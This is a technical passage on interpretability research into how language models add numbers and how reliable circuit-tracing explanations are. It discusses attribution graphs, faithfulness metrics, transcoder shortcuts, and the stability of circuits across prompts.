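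Academic citations are the least obvious case. In one, the model must predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph contains five features that also appear in the graphs of plain sums, along with one group of features for journals founded around 1960 and another for journals founded in years ending in 0.

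Lindsey and colleagues tested the connection by suppressing _6 + _9 on the citation. The direct effect on the answer was weak, but the indirect effect through the sum features was strong enough to change the predicted year. They then replaced _6 + _9 with the lookup feature for _9 + _9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is more convincing than the suppression experiment on 36 + 59 because the new final digit matches the one implied by the feature's label. It is still one swap in one citation, and they describe no such test for the astronomical or cost tables.

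The output of a lookup feature can be an intermediate result instead of the final answer. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as an answer, but they also feed features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the second use. Lindsey and colleagues call the graph suggestive of a general strategy. An auditor may therefore find a feature promoting 9 active even when the model correctly computes 27.

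Llama 3.1 8B also seems to share addition machinery between tasks. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a group of neurons in layer 18 that takes part in both ordinary sums and questions about weekdays and months. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one pass. The neurons compute the sum separately on dials with different periods, as in the periodic account. Individual neurons respond in very similar patterns across the tasks.

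Goodfire also changed the sum on all the dials together while the model answered a question about months, and the month in the answer changed with it. This is close to a test of whether later layers read the answer from one shared representation of the sum. Because the changes were many times larger than the values that occur naturally, Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete." The experiment shows that the dials can control the answer, but how much they contribute at their normal strength is less certain.

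### The model's account of its own addition

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95, and they asked it to explain briefly how it got that. Haiku described the method taught in schools, in which 6 + 9 makes 15, the 1 carries over, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. The graph they computed for the 95 in this conversation contained the same input, add, lookup and sum features as the graph for the shorter prompt.

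Part of the reply is compatible with the graph, since the _6 + _9 feature computes the last digit from the operands' last digits. But the graph doesn't show a carry. The model estimates the size of the total from the approximate size of both operands, and this estimate doesn't depend on the result of 6 + 9.

The changed answers don't show whether the model uses the school method. That method would also give 98 if the model used the 9 twice, because 9 + 9 makes 18, which also carries a 1. Better evidence against the school method is that the sum ~92 feature stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path. If the tens digit depended on a carry from that path, the feature should have changed too.

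A more direct test would replace the _6 + _9 lookup feature with one for digits that produce no carry, such as _1 + _1. If the model carries, it would then add only 3 and 5 for the tens digit and answer 82. If it uses separate paths, it would combine a last digit of 2 with a total near 92 and answer 92.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two abilities. It learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where people describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its internal computation until the answers were right, and nothing in that process required the explanation to match the computation. An auditor therefore can't treat the model's description of a calculation as a record of it, even when both the description and the answer are arithmetically correct.

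### An independent attempt on a known circuit

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tries the method on a circuit researchers had already studied, the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. Its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has 589,824 features, with 79 active on an average token. It uses a plain ReLU, which sets only negative values to zero, instead of JumpReLU.

Goodfire took the graph for the start year 1711 and selected the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely answers. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and measured how strongly each selected feature directly promoted every possible end year after every start year.

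The broad route matches the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found. Many features lead from the start year's last two digits to the final position, and they are most concentrated in the later layers. The individual features match less well. Hanna and colleagues showed neurons that promote years above the start year and suppress those below it, with the boundary moving as the start year changes. Several of Goodfire's features behave differently:

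- The most influential feature for the answer 18 is one of those that promote large years almost regardless of the start year. It would promote 62 after a start year of 90.
- Besides the feature for start years close to 11, there is one that is active only when the start year is exactly 11.
- A feature ranked 14th of 137 promotes small numbers after start years below 27 and suppresses larger ones, which is roughly the opposite of the task.
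- The feature for even years after odd ones ranks 6th of 146 for the answer 20. It is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it represents contrast in general.

Goodfire concludes that CLTs can find relevant structure with much less manual work than the original study required. That seems fair for finding candidate features, but the work is weaker evidence that the mechanism replicates, because Goodfire reports no interventions on those features. Hanna and colleagues showed that their circuit preserved about 90% of the model's performance, and there is no comparable figure for the CLT features.

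These labels are also uncertain. The feature that promotes large years regardless of the start year appears sensitive to earlier dates in ordinary text, where it is most active on the later years in a chronology. The feature that requires a start year of 11 is active after many other numbers in ordinary text. Goodfire could not explain these differences, but notes that its measure considers each feature in isolation and was designed for the original model's components. It also selected every feature from a single prompt, and suggests that combining scores over many prompts might remove some irrelevant features and produce a circuit closer to the one Hanna and colleagues found.

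## Whether the explanations are faithful to the model

Goodfire's greater-than study included no interventions. Without them, an explanation can include plausible components that the model doesn't use, or uses differently than described. Existing tests of faithfulness measure different things, so a circuit can pass one and fail another.

### Sufficiency, necessity and mechanism

A circuit is sufficient if it still produces the model's answer when researchers ablate everything else. It is necessary if the model no longer produces that answer when they ablate only the circuit. An account of the circuit's mechanism is correct if interventions inside the circuit have the predicted effects.

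If two separate groups of neurons can each determine that 27 + 48 ends in 5, either may be sufficient for the last digit, but neither is necessary because the other can replace it. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity a somewhat restrictive standard because they often see several mechanisms contribute to one answer in parallel. A component may also be necessary for addition without doing any arithmetic, such as an early MLP that prepares every token for later layers.

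Removing any large part of a network does some damage, so a test of necessity needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs, drawn from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If a model gets 90% of sums right, 81% with the control set removed and 36% with the circuit removed, the necessity is (81 − 36) / 90 = 0.5. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 54 percentage points, but removing an arbitrary set of the same size would have lowered it by 9.

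A circuit can pass both tests while its mechanism remains unknown. The greater-than circuit, for example, may be a lookup table. To test a mechanism, researchers have to predict a particular change in the model's output, as when Lindsey and colleagues swapped a lookup feature and changed the year the model predicted in a citation.

Researchers use "faithfulness" loosely. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, follow earlier circuit studies in using it to mean sufficiency, which is how well a circuit captures the full model's performance. An auditor usually can't learn anything about a circuit's mechanism from a report that it is "87% faithful".

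### One circuit, two scores

The usual score for sufficiency is

score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit.

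The ablation affects two of the three numbers. In this invented example, the prompt is 44 + 22, and m is the logit of 66 minus the logit of 22.

| Ablated parts replaced by | Circuit | Empty circuit | Full model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from an unrelated sum | 3.3 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Averages over sums with results in the sixties | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.30 |

The averages still encode that the result is in the sixties, so even the empty circuit scores 66 higher than 22 by 2.0 points. Only 2.0 points remain, and the circuit accounts for 0.6 of them. The circuit's own result also changes because the ablated parts give its components different inputs.

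Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.80 measures how much of the whole preference for 66 the circuit accounts for, while the 0.30 measures how much the circuit contributes once the rough size of the result is given. An auditor worried about totals that are off by one or two would care more about the 0.30.

A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. The circuit must therefore be missing components that work against that answer, so the result is no better than a score of 1.

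### How the choice of ablation changed published results

Researchers have to make several such choices. Miller and colleagues list six:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- whether to ablate all token positions or only some
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in an altered one
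- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, including that of Hanna and colleagues, and no two had made the same six choices.

Similar-looking tests of a circuit are not always equivalent. A researcher can run the model on the real prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run it on an altered prompt and restore the circuit's activations from the real prompt. In the second test, information from the real prompt can reach the answer through edges outside the circuit.

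Miller and colleagues then re-tested published circuits. The best-known one completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The researchers who found it in GPT-2 had reported that it recovers 87% of the logit difference between the two names. They had defined the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole attention heads, which left many edges outside the circuit intact. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead, it recovered nearly 150% of the logit difference on average.

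The 87% figure also depended on how many prompts were averaged. Miller and colleagues could reproduce it by averaging over about four prompts, but larger samples gave higher scores. They suspect that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular wrong names and pushes the model towards those names.

Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, with some above 10,000%. Such values arise when the full model's logit difference between the correct and incorrect names is close to zero, because the score divides by that difference. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model and 3.2 for the circuit on one prompt, and 0.1 and 0.6 on another. The circuit scores 80% and 600%, an average of 340%. Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's instead gives 1.9 / 2.05, or 93%. The original study used this second method, which conceals how poorly the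 circuit matches the model on individual prompts.

The choice of replacement values mattered just as much for a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that names the sport a famous athlete plays. Switching from average values to values from another athlete's prompt reduced its accuracy to zero. There are three possible sports, so a model given only average values is right a third of the time by chance. Values from another athlete's prompt push the model towards that athlete's sport, which is the wrong answer.

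Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the circuit's task. Replacing activations with averages over similar prompts preserves what those prompts share, so the circuit only has to account for their differences. Replacing activations with zeros removes the shared part too, so the circuit must also include the components that determine what kind of answer is due. Hanna and colleagues replaced activations with those from the same sentence with 01 as the start year, so their greater-than circuit didn't have to include the components that make GPT-2 predict a two-digit number. The choice of ablation may also partly explain why Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted model worked with one kind of average but failed with four other ablations.

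The same problem affects comparisons of circuit-finding methods. One comparison tested three methods on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so researchers knew the correct circuits in advance, and all three did fairly badly. But the reference circuits were based on replacing activations with zeros, while the methods replaced them with values from other prompts, and two of the methods ablated components instead of edges. When Miller and colleagues made the ablations match, all three methods recovered the reference circuits perfectly. A ranking on a shared test set such as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes tasks like the multiple-choice one that Li and Subramani use, should likewise be read as a result for a particular ablation and metric.

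### Testing an attribution graph against the model

An attribution graph's completeness and replacement scores cannot show whether the original model works the way the graph describes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and compared the effects with what the graphs imply.

In one test, researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded the activations of later features. They then ranked pairs of features by one feature's influence on the other in the graph, and again by the measured effect. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse. A feature's influence on the answer also predicted how much removing it changed the model's output, and was a better predictor than its direct edge to the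 answer or its activation strength.

The rank correlation of 0.72 is encouraging, but it does not show whether the graph gets the size of an effect right. Ameisen and colleagues also ignored the sign of each effect, so the test cannot show whether one feature excites or suppresses another as the graph implies. Some of the agreement is nearly guaranteed, because the experiment nearly always confirms a direct edge when attention is frozen. The correlation for long chains alone is therefore probably lower.

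A broader test compared how activations shifted in the local replacement model and the original when the same change was made to both. The test used the 18-layer research model, not Claude 3.5 Haiku. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

A cosine of 0.8 means that the two shifts point about 37 degrees apart. If both have length 1, the squared error between them is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the reported figure. At that angle, adjusting the length of the replacement model's shift could reduce the error only to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. So one layer later, the replacement model seems to get the size of the shift about right, and most of the error is in its direction. This is a rough reading, because both reported figures are averages.

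The errors compound over later layers. A vector's direction gets worse gradually, but its size can become completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors come from the rescaling steps, which in the original model adjust when a vector grows or shrinks but in the replacement model are frozen. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction.

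The predictions of the graph of 36 + 59 are therefore probably most reliable for neighbouring steps. The suppression experiments on that graph still went largely as expected, perhaps partly because they are much less demanding than the general test. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features and check only whether the effects go in the right direction. They also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect.

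Researchers also choose the strength of the intervention. Multiplying a feature's activation by −1 often does too little. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", suppressing the feature that promotes an A as the second letter had only a minor effect at −1 but a clear one at −5. The feature may therefore be only part of the real mechanism. An auditor should also ask how many strengths and layers the researchers tried, because a prediction with both fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

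### A transcoder that skips a step

A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output perfectly and still compute those outputs differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in their 18-layer model's completion of "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) represents Copenhagen once, in layer 1, and its graph omits this interaction. If the interaction does occur in the original model, the CLT's account of the model is wrong.

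In a real model, nobody knows the true circuit. Researchers have therefore demonstrated the problem in a toy network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and calculates whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first MLP has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

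The second MLP has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one of the two pairs meets the condition, i is 0. The network therefore needs two steps, and the second depends on the result of the first.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both MLPs perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and write the outputs of both MLPs at once. Its graph shows the inputs leading directly to i.

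Intervening on e in the example above shows the difference. Setting e to 0 in the real network changes i from 1 to 0, because 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. In the CLT's graph, i doesn't depend on e, so it should stay at 1. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network recovered the correct two-step circuit, since its first-layer features cannot write to the second layer.

The CLT's sparsity loss encourages the shortcut. For one feature, this loss is λ × tanh(c × ‖D‖ × f), where ‖D‖ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. Suppose λ, c and the activation f are all 1 and each decoder vector has length 1. A single feature that writes to both layers has a norm of √2, so its loss is tanh(1.41) = 0.89. Two features that each write to one layer have a total loss of 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. If both versions reconstruct the outputs equally well, training favours the single feature.

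One proposed remedy is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors. In this example, that would raise the penalty on the shortcut only to tanh(2) = 0.96, still well below 1.52. An informal attempt on Qwen 3 models barely changed how active features were spread across layers. Preventing features from writing to distant layers might work better, but would remove some of the short paths that make CLT graphs readable.

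The toy network is an easy case for the shortcut, because a table of 16 inputs is small. With many more possible inputs, a complete table would need far too many features, which should push the CLT towards the real intermediate steps. The preliminary evidence from language models suggests that some shortcuts remain:

- In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In comparable per-layer transcoders, the numbers were similar throughout.
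- In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's direct contributions to the answer came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions accumulated steadily over all layers.
- Gemma-2-2B can continue the text of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, while the CLT graph looked like pure memorisation.

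For the licence, the researchers found that suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and that the same features worked on an invented licence. This supports the per-layer account but doesn't prove it, because the model may combine general and memorised routes. The first two findings are also compatible with a CLT that correctly merges features the model merely repeats from layer to layer.

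The bias could also affect the arithmetic graphs. A CLT that skips steps would produce direct connections like the one from Haiku's _6 + _9 feature to answers ending in 5, so some of these shortcuts may come from the CLT rather than from Haiku.

### More than one explanation can fit

Two competing explanations might both pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this a problem of identifiability, by analogy with statistical models whose parameters cannot be uniquely determined from the data. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation, including a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

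In the first of two searches, they looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and then for logical operations that match the activations of the neurons in those parts. They found many parts that computed XOR perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each.

In the other approach, Méloux and colleagues began with a candidate algorithm. One way to compute XOR, for example, is to check whether at least one input is true and then exclude the case where both are. If the network uses this algorithm, each of these intermediate results should exist somewhere in it. To test a possible location, they copied in the activations from a run on another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They tested two algorithms on the XOR network and found perfect implementations of both, each in several places.

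Explanations can coexist if they serve different purposes or describe a system at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled this out by fixing the purpose and the kind of simplification, so the explanations they found do conflict. Those explanations also had perfect scores, so stricter thresholds on the same tests would not have eliminated any of them.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or let people control it. Another is to adopt stricter criteria, and a third is to require that an explanation pass several kinds of test.

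The pragmatic reply suits an audit fairly well. Two accounts of addition that predict the same errors and the same responses to interventions are equally useful to an auditor. The difference between them matters when their predictions differ for untested inputs. GPT-J may be such a case, since an account based on angles and one based on partial rules both explain much of its behaviour but imply different patterns of error across operands.

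It is unclear how far the result extends to language models, because the networks were tiny and learned only simple logical functions. But the exhaustive search that revealed the rival explanations is impossible in a large model, so one published circuit for a task gives little indication of how many others would have scored as well.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises a more basic objection, that interpretability methods can also "explain" untrained networks. An untrained network has random weights and has learned no procedure, so any procedure a method finds in it is an artifact of the method. The title refers to a demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some brain regions appeared to respond, because the standard analysis ran thousands of statistical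 tests without correcting for their number.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports a related experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The networks under study were trained, so this is not the same as explaining an untrained network. But it shows that a good score does not guarantee that the features reflect anything in particular about the model.

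To answer this objection, researchers have to run the same analysis where it ought to fail, and some arithmetic studies did. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers in shuffled order, it lost its effect. There is no such comparison for the 91% of important neurons in Llama-3-8B that follow at least one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules. A useful one would classify neurons from an untrained copy of the model with the same rules and the same 60% threshold. The 91% would mean a great deal if 20% of the untrained neurons passed, but very little if 80% did.

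An explanation is less likely to pass a test by accident if the test intervenes on the model than if it only describes the activations. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature, from the claim that it is present in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. For claims near the top, they require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. An untrained model cannot add, so an intervention that tests an explanation of it has no correct answers to preserve or destroy.

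### Does an addition circuit belong to addition?

A circuit can also be necessary for addition because the model needs it for every task. Li and Subramani tested for this on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each task, they extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples and kept the units that appeared in at least half of the circuits. Then they set these units to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on that task and on the other five.

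If a circuit is specific to its task, removing it should hurt performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit would. The table shows the average difference in percentage points, with one column for each of two fast methods of scoring units. These are the averaged-gradient version of attribution patching and a variant called relevance patching.

| Units in the circuit | Averaged gradients | Relevance patching |
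|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For circuits found using whole components and averaged gradients, a task's performance fell almost as much when another task's circuit was removed as when its own was. These circuits consist largely of the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of those heads attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, a common general-purpose behaviour.

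Changing the scoring method could also alter a circuit more than changing the task. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods had a Jaccard overlap (the units they share divided by all units in either) of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when both came from averaged gradients.

The overlap may reflect the model rather than a failure of the method, because models may reuse general operations for many tasks, a possibility Li and Subramani themselves raise. It may also arise because setting a whole MLP to zero is crude. An MLP that adds numbers may also do other work that every task needs. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. This weakens the second explanation but does not rule it out, since an average also replaces the MLP's entire output.

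Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into the part both tasks share and the parts that belong to only one task. For five of the six tasks, removing the shared part did the most damage. Addition was a partial exception, since removing the components outside the shared part reduced accuracy on sums by 95%, compared with 25% on other tasks. This fits the finding of Kisako and colleagues that arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate. They compared edges, and two tasks can use the same MLPs through different edges, so their results can show a separation that comparing whole components would miss.

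A sharp fall in accuracy on sums after ablating a component is not enough to show that the component does arithmetic. An auditor would also want to test the same ablation on unrelated tasks, such as copying a number or answering a question about the text. Circuits made of neurons are more likely to pass this check, but few of the neurons in the circuit for one sum reappear in the circuit for another.

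## Whether the explanations hold across prompts

If the circuits found for 27 + 48 and 36 + 59 share few neurons, the model may handle the two sums differently, and an auditor would have to test many more operands. It is also possible that the model handles both sums the same way but the method for finding circuits returns a different circuit for each, in which case the auditor would have to find a better method.

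A difference between two explanations can mean different things depending on what changed between them. In the table, "noise" means variation from a limited sample of prompts or an approximate score.

| What changes | What stays the same | What can explain a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | Model, wording, method | Mechanism or noise |
| Wording or notation | Model, sum, method | Mechanism or noise |
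| Sample of similar prompts | Model, task, method | Noise |
| Pruning threshold | Model, prompt, attribution graph | Method |
| Transcoder | Model, prompt | Method |
| Training run | Architecture, training data | Mechanism or noise |

### A circuit as a statistical estimate

Researchers usually report one circuit from one dataset. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) argues that such a circuit is an estimate, like a poll result, and needs a measure of uncertainty.

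Patching gives each edge e a score S(e, x, x′) for one pair of prompts, the original x and the altered x′. A circuit for a whole task depends on the average score over all prompts that belong to the task:

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)]

Researchers can only estimate this average from a sample of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much edge scores vary between prompts in GPT-2 small, on the greater-than task and the task with two names. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its average with exact patching, and often larger than the average with attribution patching.

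This variation matters most for edges near the cut-off. Suppose two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 0.95, and only the stronger one belongs in the circuit. If each edge's standard deviation equals its average and the errors are independent, a sample of 100 prompts will rank the weaker edge higher about 36% of the time. Halving the standard deviations reduces this to about 23%, so exact patching would help but not solve the problem.

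To measure how much whole circuits change with the prompts, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling its prompts with replacement, then repeated the entire circuit search on each. They tested greater-than, the names task and a grammar task in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The average Jaccard overlap between two of the resulting circuits was 0.561, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. The two Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small.

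The average overlap was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799), although the paraphrase figure excludes the grammar task. The result for new datasets is odd because, in theory, a new dataset of the same size should change the averages about as much as a bootstrap sample does. The new datasets may have been larger or less varied.

Analysts' choices could change a circuit even more. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging and ablation. The most typical circuit had 28 edges, and the other six overlapped with it by 0.086 to 0.571. Yet six of the seven circuits each gave a different answer from the full model on 19 to 20% of prompts.

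Some of the low overlaps are partly due to differences in circuit size. The circuit with an overlap of 0.571 has 16 edges, all of which also appear in the larger, 28-edge circuit (16/28 = 0.571). The circuit with an overlap of 0.086 has 10 edges and shares only three of them with the larger circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8. They acknowledge that their measure counts all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core and changeable minor edges could fail this test. They also don't claim that instability proves a model has several equally good circuits, as the tiny XOR networks do, because noise alone could cause instability.

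### Longer operands

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off by giving each edge a number instead of deciding whether it belongs to the circuit. This "soft circuit" is

c(e) = E[L(model without e) − L(model)]

where L is a measure of performance. Sun divides a task into subtasks, such as sums with operands of different lengths, and ranks all edges by c(e) in each subtask. K(c, c′) is the Spearman correlation between two of these rankings. A model is ε-circuit stable if

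min E[K(c, c′)] > ε

where the average is over randomly drawn pairs of subtasks and the minimum is over all the ways of dividing the task that the researcher considers. Two subtasks are α-equivalent if the correlation between their rankings is at least α.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with operands of one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. At α = 0.4, all 64 belonged to one family. At α = 0.6, there were about five families:

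- operands of equal length
- lengths that differ by one digit
- a longer first operand
- a longer second operand
- a single-digit second operand

As α approached 1, every combination became its own family.

Sun then tested the model on 1,000 sums for each combination. For the same two lengths, it did better when the longer operand came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun concludes that Gemma-2-2B does not treat addition as commutative.

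The difference in accuracy is good evidence that the model handles the two orders differently, since noise in the edge scores should not vary with accuracy. The number of families is less meaningful because it depends on α. A correlation of 0.6 is also hard to interpret without the correlation between two samples of sums with the same operand lengths.

A change of circuit is not necessarily a flaw, because a model that adds well could use different components for different sums. Gemma 2 writes numbers one digit at a time, and Sun scores the next token, which is the first digit of the answer. For 52,814,307 + 6, the model can copy that digit from the longer operand, while for 528 + 614 it has to add.

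Sun makes a similar point about logical expressions. Brackets can change the order of evaluation, so a good model should process expressions with and without them differently. But brackets don't change the value of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value. When Sun added brackets to such expressions, the small model phi-1.5 still used measurably different circuits, and its performance fell by 40%.

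### Sums in words and code

Naganna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models the same sums as bare expressions, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later MLPs by their effect on the answer, then looked for neurons common to all three rankings. The overlap was highest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as they added more, so the neurons with the largest effect were also the most widely shared.

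In Llama-3-8B, Naganna and colleagues then replaced all neurons in the later MLPs except the shared ones with their averages. Keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to restore nearly all of the full model's score on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons rapidly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

They also collected problems that the model solved when written as code or as a word problem but got wrong as a bare expression. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors and 80 to 85% of the multiplication errors. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

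Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from different activations in the same circuit. The experiment is good evidence that the formats use the same neurons to express the result, but weaker evidence of where the failures begin. In the successful run, the late neurons already carry information about the correct answer, so copying their activations would correct the output even if the model had misread an operand much earlier. Copying activations from a run on a different sum would help clarify this. If the neurons carry the result, the model should give the answer to the other sum.

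Mamidanna and colleagues' stripped-down model failed on word problems, which is compatible with these findings because Naganna and colleagues left attention and the first 16 layers intact. The formats probably differ in how the operands reach the last position but share much of the later computation.

The shared neurons do not always appear to play the same role across formats. Under the rule types of Nikankin and colleagues, 53.9% of the shared addition neurons received identical labels in all three formats, and the labels for the others usually overlapped. The share with identical labels averaged 30.6% across the four operations.

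### Does one task hide several circuits?

Rai and colleagues asked whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another. For addition, they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five versions: two operands, three operands, and three English phrasings such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:". They extracted each circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another version. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than that version's own circuit by more than the noise in the test set.

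They compared versions only if these differed in a single respect, which left five pairs for addition and 136 in total.

| Result | Addition | All four tasks, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 3 | 43 |
| Only one transfers | 2 | 86 |
| Neither transfers | 0 | 7 |

In one example, addition circuits transferred in only one direction. A circuit extracted mainly from three-operand sums also covered two-operand sums, but one extracted from two-operand sums did not cover three-operand sums. This is plausible, since adding three numbers may require everything the model uses to add two, plus something more.

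The evidence that addition involves several separate circuits is therefore weak, at least for these short sums. Even the one-way results could partly be noise. Rai and colleagues estimated the noise by resampling the test prompts, but this does not show how much the circuit would change if they extracted it from another 600 prompts.

They also proposed data-driven circuit discovery, a method for finding hidden circuits. It groups prompts by which edges matter for each one, then extracts a circuit from each group. The method perfectly separated prompts from different tasks and largely separated the versions in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, including all the addition pairs, the circuits did not consistently show a clearer division than circuits from random groups. An auditor could use the groups as hypotheses, but finding two groups of sums would not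 show that a model has two ways of adding.

Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

### A ceiling and a floor for overlap

To interpret an overlap of 0.55, a researcher needs to compare it with a ceiling, the overlap between circuits when only the sample of prompts changes, and a floor, the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks.

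A floor based on randomly chosen edges would be far too low. Two random selections of 5% of a model's edges have an expected overlap of about 0.03. Li and Subramani found an overlap of 0.56 between tasks, which suggests that a real floor can be much higher, although their figure is for whole components rather than edges.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits language models use to rate texts, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5. The overlap between circuits from two halves of the same data provides a ceiling for comparisons across prompts. When they paraphrased the instructions, the new circuits overlapped with the originals by about that much, so paraphrasing had little visible effect beyond the existing noise. Renaming the field labels in the prompt noticeably reduced the overlap.

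The overlap between circuits after paraphrasing isn't quite comparable to the overlap between halves of the dataset. Paraphrasing keeps the same texts to rate, so some of the sampling noise affects both circuits in the same way. The two halves contain different texts, and each has fewer than the full dataset. The overlap after paraphrasing can therefore match or exceed the overlap between halves even if wording has a small effect. A fairer test would compare the original prompts in one half with the paraphrased prompts in the other.

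With a suitable ceiling and floor, a researcher can put the result on a common scale:

relative overlap = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.50 and the ceiling 0.70, an observed overlap of 0.66 rescales to 0.8 and one of 0.55 rescales to 0.25. The first is close to what repeated sampling would produce and the second is close to the overlap between unrelated tasks, although the raw figures look fairly similar.

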